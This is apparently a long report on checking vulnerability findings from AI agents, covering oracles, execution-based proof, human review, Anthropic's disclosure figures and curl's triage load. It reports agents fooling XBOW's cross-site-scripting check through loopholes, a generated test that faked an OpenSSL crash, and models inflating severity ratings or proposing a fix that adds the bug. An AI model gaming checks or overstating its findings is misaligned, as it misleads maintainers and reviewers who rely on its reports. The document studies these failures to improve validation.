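XBOW used canaries to search software packages from Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run applications. It tried each of several types of attack 100 times on each package. By the time of the talk, XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities, and 22 of them had received CVE numbers.

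#### Strict and loose oracles

An oracle that requires more evidence accepts fewer false positives but rejects more real vulnerabilities. Dolan-Gavitt's example is a flaw that lets an attacker read any file on a server. A looser oracle requires a single request that returns the server's password file. It accepts more false positives, perhaps because the file has a familiar format that a page could imitate. A stricter one requires a script that takes any file name and returns that file's contents. This is much harder to fake, but the oracle may reject a real flaw that exposes only some files or needs a different request for each one.

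Agents also found loopholes in XBOW's check for cross-site scripting. At first the check didn't restrict the type of web address, so an agent could submit an address that was itself a script. XBOW had also switched off a browser protection that keeps websites separate, and an agent used this to rewrite the browser's history. XBOW created a third loophole by accepting a message in the browser's log as evidence, which it did so that its tests could get past web firewalls.

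The agents fooled the check in all of these cases, even though no model was judging the evidence. Dolan-Gavitt finds canaries fairly robust against such tricks, but the team usually needs a test copy of the target to plant them in.

### When a triggered test proves nothing

Chen measured how often this kind of problem occurs in 102 tests, all from one published benchmark, that a model-driven workflow had produced for known vulnerabilities. Chen ran each test and looked for a signal, such as a crash or a message that the vulnerability had triggered. If a test produced a signal, Chen ran it again on a patched version of the software.

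Of the 30 tests with a clear result, 20 produced the same signal on the patched version. Chen also tried harmless inputs in 19 cases, and the signal still appeared in 7 of them.

The tests' own oracles were unreliable, producing both false positives and false negatives. They reported a vulnerability in 17 of the 30 cases, but in 11 of those the signal also appeared on the patched version. They missed 4 of the 10 cases in which the signal disappeared after patching. Their sensitivity was therefore 60% (6 of 10) and their specificity 45% (9 of 20).

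One test was supposed to reproduce an OpenSSL flaw that a malformed network message can trigger. It called an OpenSSL function directly with an empty pointer instead of sending such a message, and that call also crashes the patched version. A comment in the script described this as simulating the vulnerability. Another test, for the Log4Shell flaw in the logging library Log4j, reported a failure even though the attack worked, because the oracle checked for a marker file that nothing had created.

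The figures probably make the tests look somewhat worse than they were. For some system libraries, the old package sources contained no fix, so the supposedly patched version may still have been vulnerable. Chen also treats the results as exploratory because they come from a single benchmark. Still, the OpenSSL test shows why a crash on the vulnerable version isn't enough. An audit of new code has no official patch to compare with, so the harmless input and the hunter's proposed patch matter more.

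### MDASH's proving stage

Microsoft's MDASH runs code in a proving stage, after its agents have debated the candidate bugs and merged duplicates. An agent constructs an input that should trigger the bug and runs it, using AddressSanitizer for C and C++ programs. Microsoft does this only "where the bug class admits it", so a finding from MDASH may not have been confirmed by running code.

Some inputs are hard to construct without specialist knowledge. The Windows component clfs.sys reads log files in its own format and checks each block before using it. A carelessly built file fails those checks and never reaches the vulnerable code. Microsoft therefore wrote a plug-in that encodes the file layout, the order of the checks and the states the component passes through in memory. Given a candidate bug, the plug-in can build a log file that reaches the suspect code and tests the claim.

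Microsoft partly credits the plug-in for finding 96% of the known clfs.sys bugs. The plug-in also supplies knowledge that Microsoft's engineers wrote down, so the test depends less on what the model family learned in training.

The CyberGym benchmark provides an outside check on whether a system can reproduce a bug. Each task supplies vulnerable source code and a general description of the bug, and the system must submit an input that triggers it. MDASH scored 88.45%, failing about 174 of the 1,507 tasks. In some of these failures, the agent had built its input for libFuzzer, a tool that feeds test data to programs, but the task expected the format of a different tool, honggfuzz. Microsoft considers these reproductions otherwise sound and doesn't say how many there were. In an audit, the same mismatch would cause real bugs to be rejected.

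In other failed tasks, MDASH looked in the wrong part of the code. Microsoft found that 82% of those findings came from tasks whose descriptions named no file or function. A harness that hides the hunter's reasoning from the validator should therefore still pass on the exact location of the suspected bug.

### Refuting a claim or running it

Zheng and colleagues' experiments come closest to comparing a refuting agent with confirming bugs by running the code. Their system, Veritas, looks for out-of-bounds memory accesses in compiled programs, without the source code. It first uses conventional analysis to trace how outside data reaches a risky operation. GPT-5.4 then turns some of these paths into specific claims, and a group of agents tests each claim by running the program.

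The testing agents plan an input, run it under a debugger and compare the result with the claim. A crash counts only if its location and cause match the claim. If the program doesn't crash, the agents try Valgrind. If that finds nothing, they pause the program and inspect the relevant memory.

The comparison used 20 known vulnerabilities from ten projects. For seven of the projects, Zheng and colleagues also tested every candidate Veritas raised and counted every system's false positives. One version of Claude Code had extra instructions from the security company Trail of Bits for reviewing C code and removing false positives, so it is the nearest equivalent to a refuting agent. AFL++ is a conventional tool that runs programs on many generated inputs.

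| System | Known vulnerabilities found (of 20) | False positives in seven projects | False positives without giflib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7 | 186 | 55 |
| Claude Code with review instructions | 5 | 77 | 59 |
| AFL++ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Veritas | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Code's false positives fell by more than half with the review instructions, but the entire reduction came from one project, giflib, where the number dropped from 131 to 18. Across the other six projects, it rose slightly, from 55 to 59. The version with review instructions also found two fewer known vulnerabilities, though with so few cases this could be chance.

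Veritas reported no false positives among the 623 candidates in these seven projects, and two among 334 sampled from the rest. These results strongly favour execution for this class of bug. AFL++ also had no false positives, but it found only two vulnerabilities, so running code prevents false reports only if something else finds the right inputs.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of running code. Veritas and Claude Code used different models, and Veritas had its own analysis of how data moves through the program. Claude Code could also build and run the code, but it didn't have to confirm its reports that way. A fairer test would give the same list of candidate bugs to an agent that tries to refute them and to Veritas's testing agents. The false-positive count also includes any report that doesn't match a known vulnerability, so some of Claude Code's false positives may have been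 real bugs that nobody had labelled.

### What execution covers badly

Running code is a good way to confirm out-of-bounds accesses because a memory tool can detect them without information about the program's purpose. Detecting design and authorisation flaws does require that information. If changing a customer number in a web address reveals somebody else's invoice, the program hasn't crashed or broken any memory rule, so the oracle needs a rule for who may see the invoice. OpenAnt excludes many flaws of this general type, including missing functions and violations of a specification.

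A person can sometimes turn such a rule into a test. XBOW's staff planted canaries by hand in places that certain users shouldn't be able to see, and an agent found an authorisation bypass in Redmine, a project-management program. But canaries can mislead when access is intentional. Dolan-Gavitt notes that many web applications for home storage devices deliberately let users read any file on the server.

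Test runs can also miss bugs that depend on rare timing. One Windows bug that MDASH found, in the network component tcpip.sys, occurs only if another part of the system frees an object during a short interval. If each run triggers such a bug with probability *q*, the chance that *m* independent runs all miss it is (1 − *q*)^*m*. If *q* were 1 in 10,000, a number chosen for illustration, a thousand runs would miss the bug 90% of the time, and the team would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Adding a delay to the source would lengthen the interval, but the test would then run on modified code. A debugger or a modified scheduler can control the timing without changing the source.

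The test environment may also lack the setting that makes the bug reachable. Microsoft's double free, the Windows bug that spans six source files, affects computers that accept a certain kind of encrypted network connection. By default, the service has no policy for such connections, so a validator that tested the default setup wouldn't trigger the bug and would wrongly conclude that it wasn't real. The same mistake can happen when the test environment lacks the necessary hardware, production data or unusual operating system.

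Preparing a suitable environment can take a lot of work even for published vulnerabilities. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) cites a project that processed 448 CVE entries to obtain 23 usable test cases. It also cites a finding that 78.9% of CVE entries have no public proof of concept, although unpublished ones may exist for many of them. Zheng and colleagues spent more than 40 person-days preparing their 20 cases.

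### "No proof, no finding"

Cloudflare treats a finding without a working proof of concept as fake. This rule protects engineers from plausible false findings, but it can also reject real bugs that the team can't test by running code. Suppose that 20% of the 300 real candidates in the earlier invented example need equipment or settings that the team doesn't have. If the harness counted each missing test as a failure, it would discard 60 real vulnerabilities, even with a perfect oracle. Those 60 would be concentrated in certain classes, such as authorisation flaws and timing bugs, so the team could wrongly conclude that its code had few of them.

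Cloudflare's agents often lack a tool, build environment or production configuration file they need, and they can request it on a shared wishlist. By June 2026, they had written to the list 25,472 times across 128 repositories, while the harness had produced 20,799 raw candidates. One agent asked for a FreeBSD virtual machine so that it could confirm a proof of concept from start to finish.

The number is good evidence that missing test environments are a common obstacle. It doesn't measure false rejections, because both hunters and validators use the list and many agents may have asked for the same tool. Each request includes enough context for the harness to repeat the task once a person has supplied the missing item, so a candidate that would otherwise fail can still pass.

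Cloudflare's funnel is also less strict than its rule, because it keeps a category for plausible candidates that somebody needs to reproduce by hand. The company doesn't publish how many candidates fall into this category or how many turn out to be real bugs.

Other systems include the uncertainty in their verdicts. *VulValidate* uses the outcome "attacked but undecided" when an attack ran but didn't produce enough evidence to confirm or correct the vulnerability label. Under *PROBE*'s rules, the validator shouldn't reject a candidate merely because it couldn't build a proof of concept. It can instead confirm the candidate by reasoning, but only with low confidence. Such findings again depend on a model's opinion, so a team should keep them separate from those confirmed by running code.

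A harness can also leave fewer candidates untested by reusing its test environments. *Antiproof* prepares one environment for each configuration of the target and one oracle for each capability that an attacker might gain, such as running commands. Many candidates can share these, so people need to review only this small set instead of a new test for every claim. In Cloudflare's case, a single FreeBSD machine might satisfy many of the requests on the list.

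## Review by people, inside and outside the organisation

People can often judge whether the owner intended a risky feature, whether an attacker could ever get the access that the test assumed, and whether the remaining risk justifies a week of an engineer's time. Running the code can't settle these questions, but people know things that aren't in the source code. Their time is expensive, though, and a reviewer who starts from the model's argument may repeat its mistake.

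### What people know that the code doesn't show

HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws), tested Claude Mythos 5 on its own code for 30 days. Aggarwal (2026) reports in *Project Glasswing: What We Learned Running a Frontier Model on Our Own Codebase* that the first run found a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on a server. Three code changes, each safe alone, had combined to cause it. One let the program choose which method to run by name, but only from a fixed list. Another added a filter that accepted any text. The third merged the two features, so unrestricted text could reach the code that chose the method.

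The model found this flaw by following the code's history across several authors. The flaw's importance depended on the deployment, and nothing in production exposed it. HackerOne still fixed it within 48 hours, because a later change could have made it reachable. Another company might reasonably have waited. The owner has to decide how much risk is acceptable, even with a proof of concept or a second model's review.

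Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports figures compiled by Echo, a software supply-chain company, on 27 of Mythos Preview's findings that had received CVE numbers. The model had rated eight of them critical, but only one kept that rating after the maintainers (the people who look after each project) and independent scorers had assessed them. The model's rating differed from theirs in 14 of the 27 cases, and in 13 of those it was too high.

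Mythos Preview rated a finding in Temporal Server, which coordinates long-running tasks, as critical. Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. The model also overstated a flaw in the storage system MinIO, rating it critical. An outside security firm lowered the rating to high, and MinIO, which knew the product better, lowered it to medium. The attack required the cluster's root token and gave only read access.

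### How a persuasive report influences the reviewer

A model's report gives the reviewer a conclusion and a fluent argument for it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of risks in AI-assisted programming, warns that fluent explanations lead developers to check AI-written code less carefully than they would a colleague's. It cites an experiment in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but believed it was more secure. Those developers were writing code, not reviewing vulnerability reports, so the result applies here only by analogy.

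Liu and Gao also summarise research on how people use automated advice. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. A crash that the reviewer can reproduce with one command may therefore reduce over-reliance, while a ten-step argument about who controls an input may increase it.

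Suppose a reviewer receives the 410 candidates that the first validator accepted in the earlier invented example, 270 real and 140 false. Working alone, the reviewer would accept 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones, which leaves 243 real vulnerabilities and 14 false positives. Now suppose that the model's argument changes the reviewer's mind in half of the cases that would otherwise have ended in rejection. If *a* is the reviewer's own acceptance rate and *d* is the share of rejections that the argument reverses, the new acceptance rate is

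*a* + (1 − *a*)*d*

This gives 95% for real candidates and 55% for false ones. The reviewer now keeps about 257 real vulnerabilities and 77 false positives, and precision falls from 95% to 77%. Because of the argument, the reviewer keeps about 14 real vulnerabilities that they would otherwise have rejected. A good report would lead the reviewer to reverse more wrong rejections and fewer correct ones, but a team that records only the final verdict can't tell which kind was reversed.

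The same problem affects agreement rates. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic's contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reviewed reports. The model may have been right, or the contractors may have leaned towards a rating they had already seen. Anthropic doesn't say whether they saw the model's rating before choosing their own.

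A reviewer who trusts a confident report can also introduce a vulnerability by merging its fix. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and in November 2026 his team assessed 45 vulnerability claims from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that one report had the issue backwards. Its suggested fix would have replaced correct code with a version containing the vulnerability the report described.

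### A blind first verdict

A team can protect the reviewer's judgement by withholding the model's argument until the reviewer has made an initial decision. Liu and Gao cite evidence that people rely less on AI advice when they have to decide before seeing it. For a vulnerability report, this could work as follows.

1. The harness gives the reviewer the exact version of the code, the location and a one-sentence claim. It holds back the model's reasoning, severity rating and proof of concept, as well as the votes of any validators.
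2. The reviewer examines the code, documentation and deployment, then records a verdict of "real", "not real" or "can't tell". The record also states who could attack, what they would gain and which lines or settings support the verdict.
3. The harness locks that record and releases the full report. The reviewer reads the argument and runs the test on a clean copy of the program.
4. The reviewer records a final verdict. Any change has to cite a particular fact, such as a missed function call or the result of the test.
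5. If the two verdicts differ and the case is serious, a second person reviews it without seeing either of them.

For Cloudflare's parsing loop, the claim might be "this loop can read outside the message". Before reading the model's report, the reviewer would work out the step size, find out who can send messages to the parser, and record both. If the reviewer has recorded that only a trusted local process can send messages, and the report assumes an attacker on the internet, the disagreement is documented. A reviewer who read the report first might have accepted that assumption without question.

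The reviewer isn't completely blind, because the claim already suggests that something is wrong at that location. A vaguer claim would probably be worse, though, since the reviewer might spend hours looking for the bug or find a different one. The procedure also takes longer than reading a finished argument, and a reviewer may wrongly reject a complicated attack on the first attempt. The reviewer can correct that mistake in the second verdict, after reading the report.

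A team with little time could use the blind procedure mainly for claims about permissions, intent and severity. If AddressSanitizer has confirmed a memory error on an unmodified program, the reviewer is less likely to be wrongly persuaded about whether the bug exists, and can use the blind procedure only to judge who can reach it.

Blind review of accepted candidates doesn't catch real flaws that the validator wrongly rejected. HackerOne now separately tracks findings that its model raised and then dismissed, to tell whether validation is removing noise or suppressing real flaws. It would make sense for the reviewer to check a random sample of these dismissed findings as well.

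### Who pays the reviewer and who picks the cases

Engineers have long used independent verification and validation, in which a separate team checks a system that others are building. The main standard is IEEE 1012. Its current edition, *IEEE 1012-2024* (IEEE, 2025), covers systems, software and hardware. JDN, the Malaysian government's digital department, bases its rules for hiring reviewers on the 2012 edition and requires technical, managerial and financial independence.

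Technical independence means the reviewers form their own understanding of the system and use their own methods. Managerial independence means a separate organisation decides what to examine, how and when. Financial independence means the developers don't control the reviewers' budget. The US National Academies describe the general aim as freedom to work without interference or restraint. JDN adds that independence has to be visible to others as well as real.

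A blind first verdict supports technical independence, but not managerial or financial independence. If the company that built the model also chooses which candidates are reviewed and pays for the review, even honest reviewers can give a misleading picture of the whole set.

| Reviewer | What they know best | Who pays | Who picks the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house engineers | Deployment, configuration and acceptable risk | The organisation that runs the code | Its harness and security team |
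| Paid outside firms | Attack methods and similar flaws elsewhere | The client, which may be the model's developer | Usually the client |
| Project maintainers | The software's purpose and documented limits | Often nobody, sometimes sponsors or support customers | Whoever sends reports |
| Bounty reviewers | The programme's rules and earlier submissions | The programme's sponsors or the organisation running it | Whoever submits a claim |

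In-house engineers are the best placed to notice when a vulnerable code path doesn't run in production, but they have the least managerial independence. The engineer who owns the code may have a deadline, or may have written the flaw. The owner can supply the facts about deployment, but a colleague from another team should confirm any decision to dismiss a serious candidate bug.

An outside firm brings people who didn't build the system. NASA uses such teams for its own software and says that new tools and perspectives have exposed problems even in major projects like the Space Shuttle, well after they entered operation. But an outside firm may know little about the deployment, and it has an incentive to please its client. To reduce that incentive, the client should pay the same for a rejection as for a confirmation and let the firm choose some of its own cases.

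Maintainers don't depend on the model's developer for their income, and they know what the software is supposed to do. Stenberg says people often report behaviour that curl's documentation already describes or warns about. But maintainers also have to fix whatever they accept, so their workload can affect what they count as a vulnerability. curl has gradually raised its requirements for low-severity vulnerabilities during the current surge in reports.

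Bounty reviewers don't necessarily provide another technical opinion. The Internet Bug Bounty, a crowdfunded programme for open-source software, required finders to report a flaw to the project's maintainers first. It paid only after the maintainers had acknowledged and fixed the flaw and published an advisory. According to HackerOne's rules (2026), its team then checked whether the submission was eligible. Payment therefore depended mostly on the maintainers' judgement.

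### Anthropic's outside review

Anthropic has published the largest set of figures on people reviewing a model's candidate vulnerabilities. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues described the process used for Mythos Preview, which began with same-family validation. One agent searched for a bug, and a second agent running the same model then received the first one's report with the question "Can you please confirm if it's real and interesting?". Anthropic then sent the most severe bugs to professional reviewers.

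Six outside security firms now do most of this work. They reproduce each issue, decide whether it is real, rate its severity and write the report for the maintainers. The May figures below come from Help Net Security and from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
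| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without the outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects and reported vulnerabilities to 281 of them. A copy of the dashboard's text in Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, confirms what the 281 figure refers to. Help Net Security mistakenly gives it as the number of projects the May candidates came from. By November, Anthropic had reported vulnerabilities to 680 projects.

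The outside firms did not check about 71% of the reports sent to maintainers by May, or 63% of those sent by November. One reason, according to Anthropic, is that some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. In April, Carlini and colleagues had said that contractors were validating every report before it went out. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* still says that a human researcher has generally confirmed each report. That researcher could be a member of Anthropic's staff, but according to the dashboard, the reports that the firms did not check may contain false positives.

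#### Why 90.8% doesn't describe the other candidates

The firms' results may not hold for all 23,019 candidates, because the 1,900 they reviewed were not a random sample. Anthropic prioritises critical and high-severity findings, and its published figures show that this strongly affected which candidates were reviewed. A random sample of the same size would have given a good estimate for all the candidates, with a margin of error of only one or two percentage points.

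By May, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 candidates high or critical, and reviewers had assessed 1,752 (28%) of them. If nearly all of those 1,752 are among the 1,900 that the firms reviewed, the firms had reviewed only about 150 of the other 16,817 candidates, or less than 1%. This estimate is approximate because Anthropic's own staff assessed a few of the 1,752, but the sample still provides very little information about most of the candidates.

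Let *u* be the share of the 21,119 remaining candidates that are real. The precision of the whole set is then

(1,726 + 21,119*u*) / 23,019

The overall figure is 90.8% if *u* is 90.8%, 53% if *u* is 50%, and 26% if *u* is 20%. The outside firms' results are compatible with all three. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines candidates as every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis before any triage, so some of the unreviewed ones may be little more than guesses.

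There is reason to expect a fairly high *u* for memory errors. Carlini and colleagues used AddressSanitizer to confirm crashes and had not yet found a false positive in their work on the video library FFmpeg. This supports a high *u* for candidates with a reproducible crash, but not for claims about permissions or program logic.

Anthropic made a narrower extrapolation, using only the 6,202 candidates rated high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094, or 62.4%, as high or critical. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 and estimated that Mythos Preview had found nearly 3,900 such vulnerabilities. This still assumes that the reviewed candidates resemble the others. Reviewers may have started with the clearest reports, the easiest projects to build or the maintainers most likely to respond.

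The same figures also weaken the April result on severity. Of the 1,587 candidates in this group that reviewers considered real, they lowered the model's rating from high or critical for 31%. That is hard to reconcile with the exact agreement in 89% of the 198 earlier reports, unless those reports were unusually clear.

The rise to 94.2% in November is just as hard to interpret. Subtracting the May counts gives about 96% for the later reviews. The models may have improved, Anthropic may have picked better candidates, or the firms may have become more lenient.

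#### When a real bug isn't a vulnerability

Anthropic's rate of real findings includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because the code is unreachable or the attack falls outside the project's threat model. Anthropic includes them because the firms judge a report before the maintainers see it. Anthropic recommends treating the rate as only one proxy for impact and considers patches a more reliable, though slow, proxy.

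curl's 45 reports show how much the definition can matter. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classified 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs at all, and the last was the backwards one. So 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, identified a real problem, but only 11% identified what curl considers a vulnerability. The first figure happens to be close to the outside firms' rate.

The comparison is limited because the scanner had rated 44 of the 45 findings as low severity, whereas the firms mostly reviewed findings with high ratings. The firms also would not necessarily have accepted all 36 ordinary bugs. In September, an Anthropic researcher had used the same scanner to find a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on a curl user's machine. The curl project rated that flaw high severity. The batch of 45 still shows that two competent groups can inspect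 the same code behaviour and report very different precision if one checks whether the behaviour is wrong and the other checks whether it endangers users.

#### Checking Anthropic's records

Anthropic also publishes a ledger of cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from the details of each finding it has reported or plans to report, including the severity ratings at the time. When Anthropic later reveals a finding, anyone can recalculate the hash to check whether the text has changed. This helps prevent Anthropic from rewriting an assessment afterwards. The ledger doesn't show how Anthropic chose these findings, because it had 7,349 entries in November and most candidates weren't in it.

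VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found 421 patched findings on an earlier version of the dashboard but only 202 marked as fixed in the ledger. Anthropic lowered three totals between October and November after finding duplicates and withdrawing some reports. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the figures puzzling and criticised the company for asking readers to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic withholds the details because attackers could use them before users have installed a fix. An outside auditor with confidential access could address both concerns, provided the auditor, not Anthropic, drew the sample.

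### The shortage of reviewers

Between May and November, the number of Anthropic's candidates grew by about 14,900 and the number of outside reviews by about 4,500. The number of unreviewed candidates rose from about 21,000 to about 31,600. The comparison is rough because the November total also includes candidates from other Claude models.

Maintainers have had the same trouble for longer. curl ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026, after the share of reports it could confirm had fallen below 5%. At that rate, the team reads more than 20 reports for every real vulnerability. *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that the team moved reporting to GitHub, regretted it, and returned to HackerOne on 1 March without the rewards.

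The quality of reports then recovered. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), the confirmed share was back to 15% or 16% by April, but the team was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025. At a rate of 5%, 100 reports would give curl five vulnerabilities to fix, while 200 reports at 15% would give it 30. Better reports reduced the time wasted on false ones but greatly increased the real work.

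In July, curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public on GitHub and kept only high and critical ones private on HackerOne. Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help assess the reports and write fixes. Anyone can now object when curl rejects a public report, which gives the project a check on mistaken rejections that it lacks for private reports. But attackers also learn about the less serious flaws a little earlier.

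HackerOne paused new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty on 27 March, saying that AI-assisted research had expanded discovery and that open-source projects' capacity to fix flaws hadn't kept up. The programme was still paused in late May, when a spokesperson gave The Register a statement that Blizine (2026) reposted. The JavaScript platform Node.js had paid rewards through the programme since 2016 but had to stop, according to its announcement, *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. These programmes had given independent researchers a reason to examine open-source code, and volunteer projects can't easily replace the money.

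A team that scans other people's software therefore can't simply leave final validation to the maintainers. Anthropic says it agrees a pace with a project before sending large numbers of findings, and some maintainers have asked it to slow down. However, for reports sent from 1 January 2027, it plans to publish details after 30 days for high and critical vulnerabilities and 45 days for others, down from 90 days under its earlier policy. Maintainers can request extensions. The shorter deadlines may lead to faster patches, but they also leave maintainers less time for a careful initial assessment of each report.

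### When the outside reviewer uses the same model

A reviewer from another company may still paste the candidate into a model from the hunter's family and return its answer. The client would then have paid for a reviewer under separate management and received something close to another vote from the same model family. The survey on AI-assisted programming also cites evidence that model reviewers can judge code poorly while giving plausible reasons, so a well-written rejection doesn't prove that a person did the analysis.

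This is a realistic concern because almost everyone in the process now uses AI tools. In autumn 2026, Stenberg said that all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI. Reporters rarely name the model. In June, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* described how an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits had spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI, presumably using OpenAI's models. The result was 22 issues, of which curl had confirmed one as a vulnerability. curl's own maintainers use several AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security, and HackerOne offers open-source projects AI-assisted triage.

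A skilled reviewer can use a model to find the relevant files and still reach an independent verdict. But the client needs to know at what stage the reviewer used a model and which family it belonged to. Anthropic describes the steps its six firms take, but not which AI tools they use.

Simply asking may not be enough. curl once required reporters to declare whether they had used AI. As LWN reports, that worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Those reporters were anonymous and wanted a reward, whereas a security firm has a contract and a reputation to protect. A client can use the contract to make the answer checkable. Useful terms would require the firm to:

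- name every model and version used on each case, including those built into other tools or used by subcontractors
- record the human verdict before giving the candidate to any model
- keep the prompts, outputs and test logs so that the client can inspect a sample
- get permission before using the hunter's model family, and mark any case where it did
- write a short explanation of each verdict without AI help

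The last term is based on Stenberg's advice to people who report bugs. He wants them to open with a human-written paragraph that explains the problem in a few sentences, since someone who can't write it probably doesn't understand the flaw yet. A client can go further and ask the reviewer to explain a few randomly chosen verdicts on a call.

A complete ban on reviewers using AI would be hard to enforce and might exclude good reviewers. Restricting its use only for the first verdict is more practical. If a firm uses the model family that found the bugs at that stage, the client can still count the result as another same-family check and send the most serious cases to someone else.

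## How to measure independence, and what each check costs and covers

A second check costs money whether or not it is independent of the first. A team can use its own candidate bugs to measure how often two validators make the same mistake and how many real bugs they reject, and to roughly estimate how many bugs no hunter has reported.

### Correlation on candidates with known answers

To measure correlation, the team sends both validators candidates it already knows to be real or false. It counts how many both accept and solves the earlier formula for *r*, separately for the real and false candidates.

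Suppose two validators each accept 40 of 200 known false candidates. If they were independent, they would both accept about 8 of the same candidates. An overlap of 14 gives an *r* of about 0.19, and an overlap of 27 gives about 0.59. With 200 cases, the 95% ranges are roughly 0.03 to 0.34 and 0.45 to 0.73, so the team can tell these two correlations apart. With 50 cases, the ranges are twice as wide and overlap.

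The false candidates should come from the team's own hunter and include some that the first validator rejected. If the team has labels only for candidates that reached a person, the first validator accepted all of them, so the formula gives no value for *r*. For the real candidates, the team can use bugs it has already fixed and show the validators the old code. Unpublished bugs are best, because a model may have memorized famous ones in training.

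Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, warn that rediscovering a known bug is much easier than finding it the first time, because someone has already narrowed the search. This matters less for a validator, which receives the bug's location anyway, but the harness still has to withhold the patch and the published advisory.

One value of *r* for all bugs can hide large differences between classes. *Agents vs. agents* describes how Elastic, a search and security software company, uses Claude to assess bug bounty reports. Five rounds of rule changes, tested on 300 past reports, raised the system's agreement with human decisions from 75% to 84%. Elastic then ran the system on all 3,317 past reports and found errors that the sample had not revealed: it accepted too many false injection reports and rejected too many real cross-site scripting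 flaws.

Percentage agreement is also a poor substitute for *r*. Elastic's system agreed with human engineers on 85% of 764 reports, but it rejects roughly 70% of the reports it receives. Two reviewers who each rejected 70% at random would still agree on 58%.

### Auditing the rejects

In Agarwal's campaign on the colour-management library lcms2, the agents examined a suspected integer overflow in CubeSize(), the kind of wraparound error found in matio. In the fourth round, every reviewer voted to drop the candidate. The smallest triggering input they knew of was 174 MB, and they saw no plausible way for an attacker to deliver it.

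Agarwal overrode the vote with the help of another agent that searched for other dimensions that would cause the overflow. It found a 4.8 KB trigger, about 36,000 times smaller, and the bug was assigned CVE-2026-41254.

The reviewers reasonably objected to a 174 MB trigger, but they assumed that the smallest trigger they knew of was the smallest possible. Anyone auditing rejected candidates should therefore check whether the stated reason rules out the bug or only the attack in the report. Agarwal proposes an agent that tries to revive every unanimously rejected candidate, but has not tested one. Nobody has sampled the roughly 135 candidates that stayed rejected, so they may include other real bugs.

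Findings that a model raises and then drops need their own sample, because the share that are real bugs may differ from the share among findings the validator rejects. HackerOne already tracks dropped findings but hasn't published how many were real.

In the invented example of 1,000 candidates, the first validator rejects 590. Suppose a person examines a random sample of 100 of those rejections and finds that 5 are real bugs. The estimate is then 5% of 590, or about 30 lost bugs, with a 95% range of roughly 13 to 66. If the person found none, up to about 18 lost bugs would still be plausible.

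A second model can make the audit more efficient by sorting the rejects first. In the example, a cross-family validator with *r* = 0.2 would accept 111 of the 590 rejects, including 22 of the 30 real bugs. About 19% of that group would be real, compared with less than 2% of the other 479. The auditor should sample both groups but take more from the first. To estimate the total number of real bugs among the rejects, the auditor should then multiply the share of real bugs in each sample by the size of its group and add the results.

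Simecek and colleagues audited some of the rejected findings from HoF-Bench. Their full triage process used three reviews and an arbiter. They replayed the stored reviews under more lenient rules, which let through 645 findings that the full process had rejected. A model with the answer key then compared these 645 with the published vulnerabilities, for about $4 in total, and found 70 exact matches and 28 partial ones.

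The 11% rate of exact matches applies only to these borderline cases, not to all rejects. The audit was also quick because the answers already existed, whereas a person examining new bugs would need much longer. Not every match was a lost bug, because a bug that triage rejects in one run may survive in another. The full process found 1,007 vulnerabilities, counting each once per model and test condition, and a single review would have kept 974. An auditor should therefore check whether the team has already accepted the same bug from another report.

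A random sample of accepted findings also needs checking, because a pipeline's own status labels are hard to interpret. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) questioned Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real, because its ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones. But Anthropic also withdraws an entry when an edit to its details creates a new one, so not all 247 are false positives.

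### Estimating the bugs that no hunter reported

To estimate how many bugs the hunters missed, a team can borrow a method that biologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later see how many in a second catch carry the mark. With bugs, the two catches are the lists from two hunters. If the hunters find *n*₁ and *n*₂ real bugs, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

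*n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

Suppose one hunter finds 60 real bugs and another finds 50, with 30 in common. The second hunter found half of the first one's bugs. If its 50 bugs are also half of all the bugs, the total is 100. Together the hunters found 80, so about 20 remain undiscovered.

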